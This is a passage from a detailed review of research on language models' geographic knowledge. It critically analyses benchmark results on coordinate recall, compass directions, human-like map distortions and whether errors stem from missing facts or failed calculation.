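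So the models don't depend on exact digits. The researchers take this to suggest "genuine coordinate understanding", but the test can't establish that. One kilometre is only about 0.01° of latitude, so the shifted coordinates of Paris would still begin with 48.8 and 2.3. A model could have memorised a rounded version, or seen dozens of slightly different coordinates for streets and landmarks in Paris. Noise of this size would have little effect on either kind of memory.

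The test is also weak at the city level, because the models were wrong more than 90% of the time even without noise, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Each noise level also used different questions. Province accuracy was 5.8 percentage points higher with 50 m of noise than with none. Noise can't have helped, so the difference presumably comes from the particular cities in each group, and it could hide a real effect of similar size.

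The researchers also gave models a city's name and one of its two coordinates, and asked for the other. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1°, or at most about 11 km. The models averaged 8.3% correct, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 12.4%. These low scores are good evidence that none of the models had stored GeoNames record by record, because a model that had would have done far better.

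The 8.3% may well be cities whose coordinates the models had memorised, so the result doesn't rule out memorisation. It also doesn't show how large the misses were. The researchers' example asks for the longitude of San Diego, given a latitude of 10.33384°. This latitude rules out California and apparently points to a town in Colombia. A model that placed the town 15 km too far east would fail, as would one that gave the longitude of San Diego, California.

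### When the question supplies the coordinates

The best models do far better when they don't have to remember where anything is. GPT-5.1 named the right city for only 12.9% of coordinates, but it scored 99.9% on calculating both the distance and the bearing between two given points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.9% on distance and 99.2% on bearing. GPT-4.1 also judged directions between cities better when the question included their coordinates.

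The gap between 99.9% and 12.9% partly reflects different standards, however. On the 8,610 km from Djenné in Mali to Parbhani in India, the 5% tolerance allows an error of 430 km, while in place association the next town along the road is a failure. (The paper also describes a score based on the average percentage error. On that scale, 99.9% would mean an average error of 0.1%, or about 9 km on a route of this length.)

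The models did poorly on longer calculations even when they had no facts to remember. Nine of the 14 scored zero on calculating the area of a polygon, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9%. In one case GPT-4.1 stated the correct method and then gave an area almost six times too large. Finding a point partway along a route was also hard, but answers had to be within 0.01°. GPT-4.1 missed the midpoint of a 4,200 km route from Chicago to Venezuela by about 8 km, which is close enough for most purposes but counted as wrong.

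### Larger models and further training

Larger models were generally more accurate. Country accuracy rose from 59.4% for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to 86.5% for the one with 235 billion, but city accuracy rose only from 1.0% to 2.8%. City accuracy was 10.6% for Mistral's larger model, which has roughly 123 billion parameters, and 2.6% for the one with 24 billion.

Factors other than size also matter. Mistral Large has about half as many parameters as the largest Qwen3 model, yet its city accuracy was almost four times as high. In 2023, Bhandari and colleagues found that OPT's errors were roughly three to seven times as large as those of LLaMA models of the same size. They attributed this gap to differences in design and training data.

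A newer model doesn't necessarily recall more places either. GPT-5.1 scored 84.4% on the calculation tasks, compared with 60.9% for the older GPT-4.1, but on naming cities it scored 12.9%, compared with 16.8% for GPT-4.1. This would be expected if developers had mainly improved reasoning, because reasoning can't supply the name of a town that the model never learned.

Another way to improve a model is *finetuning*, which means training it further on examples of the task. Truong and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-30B on 34,680 GPSBench questions. Its scores rose on some of the hardest calculations, from zero to 25.9% on polygon areas and from 6.4% to 25.3% on points along a route. But its scores fell on several knowledge tasks, including from 99.7% to 74.5% on sorting cities by continent and from 99.7% to 82.6% on choosing between cities of the same name. Place association improved only from 0.8%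 to 1.7%.

Finetuning can teach a model about places if the training data covers the same places as the test. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to describe what is at a given location in Los Angeles or London. Before finetuning, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 did worse than a baseline that answered each question with a random description from the training data, and Gemma4 did only slightly better. The baseline had an advantage, since its descriptions were already in the style of the correct ones. All three models did much better after finetuning on these locations. In GPSBench, by contrast, most of the cities in the place-association test would have been missing from the roughly 2,000 training questions. Learning the name of one town in Nigeria gives a model little help in naming another, whereas it can learn a calculation from a few thousand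 examples and apply it to new numbers.

### Streets and buildings in late 2026

*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a much stricter test, given to models released in the second half of 2026. Its questions cover individual businesses, churches and schools in West Lafayette, a university town in Indiana. One question asks for the coordinates of a gym called Universal Fitness. An answer had to be within 50 m of the true position, which requires a latitude correct to about 0.0005°. The main test has 70 questions, ten for each of seven kinds of task, including geocoding, reverse geocoding, directions and routes.

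Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12.0%, GPT-6 Sol 11.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 9.4% and GPT-6 Luna 3.1%. Luna, a lightweight model, rose only to 4.3% when allowed to reason at length. It reached 99.3% with access to a map database, so misreading the questions did not cause its low scores.

The direction questions, where a model had to choose one of eight compass points, raised even these low scores considerably. Luna got 20% of them right, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and those correct answers made up nearly all of its total score. No model got more than 13.3% of the geocoding questions right, and reverse geocoding scores were close to zero.

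In a smaller preliminary test, Choudhary and colleagues measured how far off GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash were on ten geocoding and ten reverse-geocoding questions in each of four American cities. Mean errors ranged from hundreds of metres to several kilometres, and were generally larger in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York. The area of West Lafayette used in the main test measures 5.8 by 4.9 km, so a program that answered every geocoding question with the centre of that area would never be more than 3.8 km out. An error of several kilometres therefore shows that a model can locate the town, but not that it has any information about the particular place in question.

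These scores can't show whether the late-2026 models would beat the 23% that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved on GPSBench, because finding a building is much harder than naming a city. For example, OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120B answered 72% of the coordinate questions correctly in the test by Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues but scored zero in West Lafayette.

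## Can models judge the direction and distance between two places?

Reno, Nevada, is north-west of San Diego, California, because the coast of California slants so far east on its way south that San Diego is further east than Reno. Most people say Reno is to the north-east, and the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 often made the same mistake. A later experiment suggests that a model can avoid it if the question includes both cities' coordinates, though the evidence is thin.

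### How people misremember maps

In *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, Stevens and Coupe (1978) attributed the Reno mistake to how people store locations. They proposed that people remember which state each city is in and that California is west of Nevada, then infer the direction between cities instead of remembering it for every pair. This usually works, but it fails where a border slants or a state has an awkward shape.

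*Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) describes several errors of this kind. Most participants put Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, presumably because Maine borders Canada and Oregon doesn't. Portland, Maine, is almost 2° further south. People made the same mistakes with invented maps they had just learned, so the errors aren't specific to American geography.

Grouping also distorts distances. Residents of Ann Arbor, Michigan, remembered two buildings as closer together if they thought of both as part of the same group, such as the university's buildings. People also straighten tilted features in memory. San Francisco Bay runs from north-west to south-east, but many people remember it as running north to south, so they think Berkeley is north-east of Stanford, although it is slightly west of Stanford. They also imagine Europe directly across the Atlantic from the United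 States, although most of it is further north. Rome, for example, is about 2° north of Philadelphia.

### The same mistakes in models

Language models learn from what people write rather than by looking at maps. In *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models*, Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) suggest three ways people's geographic errors could carry over to models. Some texts contain the errors themselves. Others simplify, for instance by describing the United States as south of Canada, which isn't true of every part of it. A model might also rely on loose associations, such as assuming that a "west coast" city must be further west than an inland one.

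The researchers first asked four models for "the intercardinal direction" between two cities, meaning north-east, south-east, south-west or north-west. In five of the ten questions, the positions of the countries or states containing the cities suggested a wrong answer. The other five were controls without this misleading cue. Each model answered each question ten times, in a new conversation each time. The table shows how many answers were right.

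| From | To | Correct answer | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | | | | | | |
| Portland, Oregon | Toronto | south-east | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tijuana | San Antonio | south-east | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wilmington, North Carolina | Philadelphia | north-east | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| San Diego | Reno | north-west | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Memphis | Milwaukee | north-east | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
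| **Control** | | | | | | |
| Santo Domingo | Miami | north-west | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Minneapolis | Chicago | south-east | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Dallas | San Antonio | south-west | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Havana | Philadelphia | north-east | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| San Antonio | Houston | north-east | 10 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

The models got 30% of the misleading questions right and 85% of the controls, but this large gap comes from very few pairs of cities. A model's ten answers to one question were usually all right or all wrong, so asking ten times added little information. The models also differed in which questions they got wrong. GPT-4 always got Memphis to Milwaukee right and GPT-3.5 never did, while GPT-3.5 did much better than GPT-4 on San Diego to Reno. If the models all simply inferred a city's position from its state, they should have failed on the same questions.

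Because GPT-4 did best, the researchers gave twelve more questions to GPT-4 alone. These covered nearness, tilted coastlines and the alignment of continents.

| Question | Correct answer | Right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | | |
| Closer to Philadelphia: Pittsburgh or New Haven? | New Haven | 0 |
| Closer to Dallas: Houston or Oklahoma City? | Oklahoma City | 0 |
| Further west: San Diego or Fresno? | Fresno | 0 |
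| Further west: Wilmington or Jacksonville, North Carolina? | Wilmington | 2 |
| Direction from Monaco to Chicago? | south-west | 0 |
| Direction from Rome to Philadelphia? | south-west | 0 |
| **Control** | | |
| Closer to Dallas: Houston or Austin? | Austin | 10 |
| Closer to Philadelphia: Johnstown or Pittsburgh? | Johnstown | 10 |
| Further west: Wilmington or Morehead City? | Wilmington | 10 |
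| Further west: Los Angeles or San Francisco? | San Francisco | 5 |
| Direction from Lisbon to New York? | north-west | 10 |
| Direction from Madrid to Boston? | north-west | 10 |

The Philadelphia question is the most striking because the two distances are so different. New Haven is about 250 km from Philadelphia, while Pittsburgh, in the same state, is about 450 km away. In 2023, GPT-4's estimates of distances between larger North American cities were off by 11–13% on average, far too little to reverse that order. The mistake looks like more than ordinary imprecision, and it is the one that the research on people would predict.

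Fulman and colleagues acknowledge that their study isn't a statistically valid assessment, and that they can't tell which of the three suggested causes is responsible. The line between misleading questions and controls is also a matter of judgement. In a related paper with 14 questions and three models, *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (2024), they classed the direction from Quito to New York as a question that wasn't misleading, and GPT-4 got it wrong all ten times. It could just as well have counted as misleading, because Quito is west of New York even though South America as a whole lies well east of North America.

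### Is Toronto south-east of Portland?

No model ever gave the expected answer for Portland and Toronto. In that case, though, the expected answer depends on what "direction" means.

Toronto (43.65° N, 79.38° W) is 1.87° further south than Portland (45.52° N, 122.67° W), or about 208 km. It is also much further east. If you compare the coordinates, Toronto is to the south-east, which is the answer Fulman and colleagues counted as correct. The other obvious definition is the initial bearing of the shortest route. With a difference in longitude of 43.29°, the two parts of the bearing formula are:

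- sin Δλ cos φ₂ = 0.6857 × 0.7236 = 0.4962
- cos φ₁ sin φ₂ − sin φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ = 0.7007 × 0.6903 − 0.7135 × 0.7236 × 0.7279 = 0.1079

The angle is atan2(0.4962, 0.1079), or about 78°. Due east is 90°, so a plane taking the shortest route leaves Portland heading 12° north of east. It reaches about 46.8° N, further north than either city, and is heading 109° when it arrives in Toronto. A pilot keeping a constant compass heading would fly at about 93.5°, slightly south of east, and travel about 40 km farther.

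"South-east" is right if you compare latitudes or hold a constant heading, and "north-east" is right if you follow the shortest route. The best short answer is probably "east", the nearest of the eight compass points for both headings, but the question required an intercardinal direction. Fulman and colleagues report that, for most of the misleading questions, the majority of wrong answers contained the nearest main compass direction. The models almost always put Toronto east of Portland.

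The two questions about Europe have the same problem. The initial bearing is 301° from Rome to Philadelphia and 305° from Monaco to Chicago, both north-west. GPT-4 scored zero because the answer key listed south-west. It may still have been wrong about the latitudes, and it probably didn't calculate a great circle before answering. But these two questions and the one about Toronto can't show that a model has a distorted idea of where the cities are, because a model with perfect knowledge could have given the same answers.

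The San Diego to Reno question and the questions about which city is closer or further west don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of human-like errors.

### Adding the coordinates to the question

Truong and colleagues repeated the 22 questions with a newer model, both with and without each city's coordinates before the question. They refer to "models" in their summary but give detailed results only for GPT-4.1. The groups in this table include the control questions.

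| Type of question | Number | Without coordinates | With coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing state or country | 10 | 70% | 100% |
| Alignment of continents | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Nearness | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Tilted coastlines | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 22 | 40.9% | 63.6% |

The improvement from 40.9% to 63.6% comes from five questions, three about states or countries and two about continents. If coordinates made no difference and each changed answer was equally likely to improve or worsen, all five would improve about once in 32 tries. This is weak evidence that coordinates help in general, though a model could plausibly compare two latitudes correctly when it is given them.

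The two continent questions that improved were probably Rome to Philadelphia and Monaco to Chicago, since GPT-4 had no trouble with the other two. If so, with coordinates GPT-4.1 switched from answers that are right by the bearing formula to answers that are right by comparing latitudes. GPSBench uses the bearing formula to name directions, so by its method the model's answers got worse.

There is also some doubt about what the model was asked. In the example Truong and colleagues print, the question is whether Toronto is north-east or north-west of Portland, but neither option matches the original answer key. They explain that with coordinates the model correctly works out that Portland is north of Toronto, which would rule out both options.

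The zeros are even harder to believe. Each question offers only two cities, so a model choosing at random would get all eight wrong just once in 256 tries on average. Half of the questions were controls, and GPT-4 had got three of those four right every time. A bias strong enough to make a model fail the misleading questions should have had no effect on the controls, or even helped with them. Elsewhere in GPSBench, GPT-4.1 picked the nearest of four cities 84% of the time. Truong and colleagues attribute the zeros to deeper limits in spatial reasoning, which coordinates can't fix, but a mistake in the format or the scoring seems more likely to me than a real inability to tell which of two cities is closer to Dallas.

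The researchers also added coordinates to 66 questions from MapEval, a test about trips and nearby places. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 81.8%, a difference of four questions.

GPT-4 had not benefited in the same way from coordinates it recalled itself. Fulman and colleagues describe cases in which it printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto but still gave what they considered the wrong direction. The models could generally state accurate coordinates when asked, but didn't seem to use them when asked only for a direction.

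### Directions on a larger scale, and a smaller one

GPSBench has a much larger test of direction from names alone. The cities in each pair are on the same continent, 200 to 3,000 km apart, and the model chooses between north, south, east and west. The 14 models averaged 51.8%, about twice what guessing would achieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with 87.2%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 64.8%. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 35.1%.

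Models still averaged only 53.6% when the question provided coordinates instead of names, even though Truong and colleagues deliberately made this version easier by using cities mostly on different continents. GPT-5.1 scored 70.7%, although it could calculate the bearing between two points almost perfectly.

The answer key may explain part of this. In one printed example, the question is which direction a point in Portugal lies from a point in western Kenya, and the expected answer is west. The bearing formula gives 321°, which is north-west and closer to north than to west. A model that calculated the bearing correctly and picked the nearest option would be marked wrong. One example can't show how common this is, but diagonal routes are a problem for any test that offers only four directions. The 51.8% for city names may therefore understate what models know.

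The newest results come from the street-level test in West Lafayette, Indiana. Choudhary and colleagues asked questions such as which way someone at the restaurant Taste of India would have to face to look at a particular university building. Without tools, Gemini 3.8 Flash got four of the ten questions right and GPT-6 Luna got two. Someone guessing at random among the eight compass points would get at least two right more than a third of the time, but at least four only about 3% of the time, so Gemini probably knew something about the layout of the town.

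Distances in the town were harder. The models had to estimate the length of driving, cycling and walking routes of 0.8 to 6.4 km to within 1%. No model managed this for more than 13.3% of the routes. A 1% margin is very strict for an answer from memory, since it allows an error of only 20 m on a 2 km walk.

### Do models understand compass directions at all?

A model could get the direction between San Diego and Reno wrong because it doesn't know where they are, or because it reasons badly about compass directions. Cohn and Blackwell tested the reasoning separately in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (2025). They gave 28 models 5,760 questions about unnamed lakes, parks, islands and roads. In one, you are walking south along the east shore of a lake and have to say which direction the lake is. The answer is west for any lake,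 so the model doesn't need to know where a particular one is.

None of these questions requires knowledge of a real place. The researchers produced them from six sentence patterns, with ten ways of travelling, six grammatical subjects ("I am", "she is" and so on) and sixteen combinations of directions. They list directions between real places as future work.

The paper they were revisiting, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2024), also included 100 simpler questions, written with ChatGPT's help. By the researchers' count, 16 of these needed only knowledge of the world, and all eight models tested got all 16 right. These questions hardly test geography, as the examples in the paper are about things like the sunset and the South Pole. The other 84 needed simple reasoning, and 87% of the models' answers were correct.

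The best score on the large set rose from 60% in 2024 (a version of GPT-3.5) to 92% in 2025 (OpenAI's reasoning model o1). Cohn and Blackwell conclude that no model is completely reliable. But nearly all of o1's errors were on one of the six question patterns, in which you are walking along one side of a road and are asked "In which direction is the road?" Some models took this to mean the direction the road runs, and the researchers accept that the wording is ambiguous. On this pattern o1 scored 55%, which implies about 99% on the other five combined.

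GPT-4.5 got every road question wrong and every other question right, which made the researchers wonder whether it had been trained on their test. Among other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 83% of the time when the answer was south-east but only 61% when it was north, and accuracy often changed with the means of travel, even though this doesn't affect the answer.

By early 2025, the best models could handle a single step of compass reasoning, but several steps in a row were harder. In *TurnBack*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models walking directions through twelve large cities and asked for the way back. They noticed that GPT-4o sometimes misjudged where a route had led. For example, a walker who goes 100 m west, then turns right and goes 300 m, ends up north-west of the starting point, but GPT-4o answered south-west.

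The researchers then checked GPT-4o's answers for the final direction by hand on 300 routes, accepting approximate answers. They write that it was right about half the time, but their figures of 68% on easy routes, 44% on medium ones and 15% on hard ones imply 42% overall. Across the whole collection, easy routes average about five turns and hard ones about thirteen. The errors are mostly failures to keep track of a sequence of turns. They are little evidence of whether GPT-4o knew the cities, because the prompts for the main task included coordinates and nearby landmarks for each step.

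## Do wrong answers come from missing facts or from failed calculation?

Both happen, and which is more common depends on the question. A model that puts a town in the wrong place is usually missing a fact, and supplying coordinates generally reduces the error. But models often fail on questions about the shape of a district or its code in a mapping grid, even when given the facts and a computer to do the calculation.

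### Asking the same question again with help

"How far is Mbélé from Bilsem?" is one of the questions in MultiGlobeQA, the large test by Böckling and colleagues. A model that gets it wrong may not know where the two places are, or it may know and miscalculate. To separate these causes, the researchers gave models each question under several conditions, including these three:

- **Question alone.** This is the ordinary closed-book test.
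- **Question and facts.** The prompt also contains the facts needed for the answer, such as the coordinates of both places.
- **Question, facts and code.** The model can also write and run short Python programs.

If supplying the facts is enough to correct an answer, the model was missing facts. If the model also needs to run code, it had trouble calculating. If it still fails with both, it may have chosen the wrong method or written a faulty program.

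A model may both lack the facts and be unable to do the calculation. Supplying the facts then doesn't correct the answer, so the gain from supplying them understates how often they were missing. The models also never had code without either the facts or a way to look them up, so the results don't show how much code would help a model that relies on its own memory of places.

*UrbanGeoEval* (2026) tests memory and reasoning with different questions. Böckling and colleagues list about 54,000 knowledge questions and 3,148 reasoning questions, covering 18 cities on six continents. A difference in scores between the two sets is harder to interpret than a difference found by repeating the same question with more help, because one set may simply contain harder questions.

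### What facts and code add

MultiGlobeQA has 46,060 questions about 201 countries and territories, built from 65 templates. The researchers computed the answers from three knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as linked statements. Their "exact match" score allows some error in numerical answers, and the tolerance for distances is at least 5%.

They tested nine models, mainly on 4,979 of the English questions. Eight have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The ninth is Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

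| Model | Question alone | With facts | With facts and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.7 | 50.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.7 | 50.3 | 61.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12.4 | 51.0 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16.5 | 48.9 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.3 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 16.7 | 38.2 | 45.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 15.1 | 34.1 | 13.5 |

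GLM-4.7-Flash did worse with code because it usually reached a limit on steps or output before giving an acceptable answer. With its reasoning mode on and a higher output limit, it scored 53.1%.

The other eight models average 18% correct alone, 47% with facts, and 59% with facts and code. Böckling and colleagues call calculation the bottleneck because 41% of questions still lack a correct answer even with both kinds of help. But facts improved the average more than code did, by 29 percentage points compared with 12.

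Not all of the 29 points represent new knowledge, because supplying facts also led some models to answer more often. The answer rate of gpt-oss-120B rose from 24% to 64%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 52% to 80%. Facts can also clarify an ambiguous question, such as "Which pharmacies are within 5 km of KFC?", which can't be answered without knowing which KFC is meant. The researchers say they added a street, neighbourhood or coordinates to ambiguous names, but this printed example has none.

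Models also have trouble finding the facts. The best score was 65.3% when the researchers supplied the facts, but 49.0% when models had to look them up in the knowledge graphs and then calculate with code, and 31.8% when they used web search instead. Having to look up the facts lowered scores most on questions that depend on 17 or more of them. Models got 35.9% of these questions right when they were given the facts and 2.2% when they had to look them up.

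### Why the closed-book scores are so low

Without help, no model reached the 28.8% baseline of always giving the most common answer, but this comparison understates how much geography the models know.

The baseline has an unfair advantage because it takes the most common answers from the answer key, which the models can't see. It scores 75.2% on yes/no questions by giving whichever answer, "true" or "false", is correct more often for each kind of question. Answering "false" to every yes/no question would score 61.0%, and only Qwen3.5-27B beat that, with 68.7%.

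The baseline also answers every question, whereas gpt-oss-120B left 76% of them blank, as the prompt allowed. Each blank counted as wrong, so the model would have gained points by guessing "false" instead.

Most importantly, many of the answers don't appear in any text. One question is about a mathematical index of how irregular the boundary of Korahe, in Ethiopia, is. A model that gets it wrong may still have heard of Korahe. Excluding yes/no questions, the open-weight models got 2.2–5.9% right and Gemini 3 Flash got 11.6%. A test of capitals, rivers and large cities would give very different results.

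Letting the models reason before answering didn't solve the problem, and seven of the nine did worse. The researchers' explanation is that the answers come from calculations on map data, so the models have no memorised answer to recall. That is plausible, but output limits also contributed. The score of gpt-oss-20B fell the most, from 16.5% to 4.5%, and 87% of its replies were cut off. Reasoning may help more with ordinary facts, as Calderon and colleagues found that it can help models recall facts from Wikipedia.

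### What still fails with facts and code

The average scores with facts and code differ enormously between types of question.

| Type | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | What are the latitude and longitude of the centroid of Ruse? | 86% |
| Direction | What direction would you travel from Lokenie to reach Kiyungi? | 85% |
| Shape | What is the perimeter of Dishu? | 26% |
| What lies within a given distance | How many people live within 5 km of Choco? | 24% |
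| Grid cells | Which grid cell at resolution 7 contains both Dy Cafe and KFC? | 11% |

The high score on coordinates is unsurprising, because some of these questions may require little more than copying the supplied facts. Population questions like the one about Choco make up more than half of their group, and the models almost never answered them correctly.

Grid cells need some explanation. Several mapping systems divide the Earth into cells and give each one a code. Geohash, one of the simplest, halves the ranges of longitude and latitude in turn, writing 1 for the upper half and 0 for the lower. For Paris, at 48.86° N, 2.35° E, the first five steps are:

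- longitude: east of 0°, so 1
- latitude: north of 0°, so 1
- longitude: west of 90° E, so 0
- latitude: north of 45° N, so 1
- longitude: west of 45° E, so 0

The result, 11010, is binary for 26, which Geohash represents with the letter "u". The geohash for Paris therefore starts with "u", and further halvings produce the remaining characters. With facts and code, models got 63.3% of geohash questions right.

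The H3 and S2 systems are harder. H3 projects the Earth onto a 20-sided solid and S2 projects it onto a cube, and both then divide each face into smaller and smaller cells. Models got 19.9% of these codes right, and no model succeeded when a question required both an H3 and an S2 code.

A program can calculate an H3 code by calling a function from a standard software library, so the arithmetic shouldn't be an obstacle. But on 61% of the grid-cell questions, the models' programs called an H3 function that doesn't exist, usually one from an earlier version of the library. The rate ranged from 5% for Qwen3.8-27B to 96% for gpt-oss-120B. These errors come from a gap in the models' knowledge of software rather than geography.

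Other failures have little to do with geography or calculation. Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the nine models, answered 19.5% of questions wrong. It declined to answer another 6.6%, reached its limit on steps or output on 6.2%, and hit a technical error on 2.4%. Qwen3.5-35B hit technical errors on 19.6% of questions, mostly because the supplied facts exceeded the amount of text the researchers had set it up to read. It scored 68.4% on the rest, the highest of any model when questions with technical errors are excluded.

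Even on the 3,619 questions where no model had a technical error, the best score was 75.2%. Böckling and colleagues are therefore right that supplying facts doesn't solve everything, but failed calculation can explain the remaining errors only if "calculation" covers a wide range of problems.

The nine models are also not the strongest available. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model from Anthropic, 109 questions with the facts supplied and let it run code. It got 73.4% right, compared with 52.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, or 64.2% with that model's reasoning mode on. Claude used Anthropic's own software for running programs, with no limit on steps, so some of its lead may come from this more favorable setup.

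The researchers chose these questions to cover all levels of difficulty about equally, which made them harder than the full test, so Claude's 73.4% probably understates how it would do on the whole test. Claude correctly answered every question that at least four of the nine models had solved. Of its 29 failures, 21 were on questions that none of the nine had solved. Some of these may have faulty answer keys, since the researchers acknowledge gaps and errors in the map data.

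### When the missing fact is a location

*Coordinates from Context* gives stronger evidence that recall is the problem. It uses 1,000 descriptions of places from Wikipedia, such as one that puts a place about midway between the English towns of Winsford and Crewe. The models had to give a *bounding box*, the rectangle of latitudes and longitudes that encloses the place. Each prompt contained the place's name and country, a description without the name, or the same description with the coordinates of the other places it mentioned. The table shows the mean distance in kilometres between the centre of the model's box and the true centre.

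| Model | Name and country | Description | Description and coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 333 | 115 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 222 | 120 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 264 | 69 | 92 |

When the models had to recall a place from its name, their errors were hundreds of kilometres. Qwen's error was still 326 km when it had to give only a central point, so the errors didn't come from having to produce a larger shape. When the models had a description and coordinates, their errors fell to between 36 and 92 km. The paper concludes that the models struggle more with producing geographic facts than with reasoning about them.

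This comparison may make the reasoning look better than it is. Winsford and Crewe are only about 11 km apart, so a model that copied the coordinates of either town would be about 6 km from the midpoint. The paper doesn't compare the models with a program that averages the supplied coordinates. That comparison would show how much reasoning the task requires.

As the middle column shows, all three models located places far better from a description without coordinates than from a name. Descriptions often mention neighbouring places or a containing region, which may be better known than the place itself. A model can therefore have useful information about an area but fail to produce it when given only an obscure name.

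Supplying coordinates also made the largest model worse, raising its error from 69 to 92 km. One of the paper's examples, a description of the Gulf of Oman, suggests why. The gulf extends from about 22.5° to 25.9° N, and Llama 405B's answer without coordinates was fairly close, at 23.7° to 26.8° N. When the prompt included the coordinates of Oman, Iran, the Persian Gulf and the Arabian Sea, the model built its box from their central points and answered 21.0° to 32.7° N. This made the box about 1,300 km tall instead of under 400 km and increased the error at its centre from roughly 210 to 350 km. The model had enough information and the arithmetic was trivial, so the error came from how it used the facts.

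The prompts may have increased some of the errors in the last column. Their worked examples swap latitude and longitude, placing Paris at a longitude of 48.859 and a latitude of 2.264, while the Gulf of Oman question labels its coordinates correctly. The models often handled this inconsistency.

Another experiment in the paper varied the source of the coordinates. A version of Qwen3-14B finetuned for this task had a mean error of 1,944 km from descriptions alone. The error fell to 628 km with coordinates recalled by Llama 70B, 241 km with coordinates from Google Maps, and 136 km with coordinates from OpenStreetMap, the source of the correct answers. Better facts gave better answers, although the swapped labels also appeared in the prompt asking Llama for coordinates and may have corrupted some of the coordinates it recalled.

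### How the questions decide the result

With the same models and method, MultiGlobeQA's results can point to either missing facts or failed calculation, depending on the type of question. On direction questions, models averaged 33% alone and 85% with facts and code, so a test with only these questions would suggest that models mostly lack facts. On grid-cell questions, 89% of answers were still missing or wrong after every form of help, which on its own would suggest that calculation is almost the whole problem.

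The overall score therefore depends on how many questions of each type the researchers include. Questions about grid cells make up about 7% of the set behind the main results but less than 4% of the full set of 46,060, because the researchers sampled the types more evenly for the smaller set. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often people ask about grid cells.

GPSBench fits the same pattern. The best models were nearly perfect at calculating distances between supplied coordinates, but most models scored zero on the areas of polygons. Calculation is a much bigger obstacle for irregular shapes than for distances, at least without code.

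A model may have stored a "missing" fact but be unable to produce it. Supplying the fact corrects the answer whether or not the model had stored it, so these experiments can't separate the two cases. Calderon and colleagues could separate them, but they warn that their finding that models store nearly all facts may not apply to facts from sources other than Wikipedia. A model is much less likely to have stored the position of a particular pharmacy or café, which may appear on a map but hardly anywhere in text.

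## Which places do models know least about, and why?

Models know least about small places, and on detailed questions they usually do worst on places in Africa and Asia, probably because their training data contain less text about these places. But the gap between regions is large in some tests and absent in others, and part of it comes from how researchers choose places and questions.

### How recall depends on coverage

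The best evidence that coverage matters comes from general trivia. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied the "long tail", the many facts that each appear only rarely in text. They searched the training data of several openly released models for documents relevant to each quiz question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when 10,000 were.

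People who could read background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of the questions. The second version did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both versions did badly on questions that had few to begin with.

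Documents that mention only the subject of a question, or only its answer, seem to help much less than documents that mention both. When the two rarely appeared together, how often each one appeared didn't predict accuracy. If the same is true of geography, a model could be trained on thousands of football results that name a village and still not learn where the village is, because it would need text that gives the name and location together.

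Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of coverage and model size together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted the scores best:

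$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one topic has a tenth as much literature as another, the sum in the brackets is 0.46 lower. A model needs about twice as many parameters to make up for that, since 1.48 × log₁₀ 2.05 is also 0.46. Model size and the number of works together explain 60% of the variation in scores.

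The formula is based on the theory that models lose rare facts because they have to store more facts than they can keep separate. Under this theory, the facts interfere with one another, and a model can recall only those that left a strong enough trace in training. The data fit this theory but don't prove it. They also cover scholarly references rather than places, although references and coordinates are both exact details that a model can't work out from general principles.

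### When a famous place has the same name

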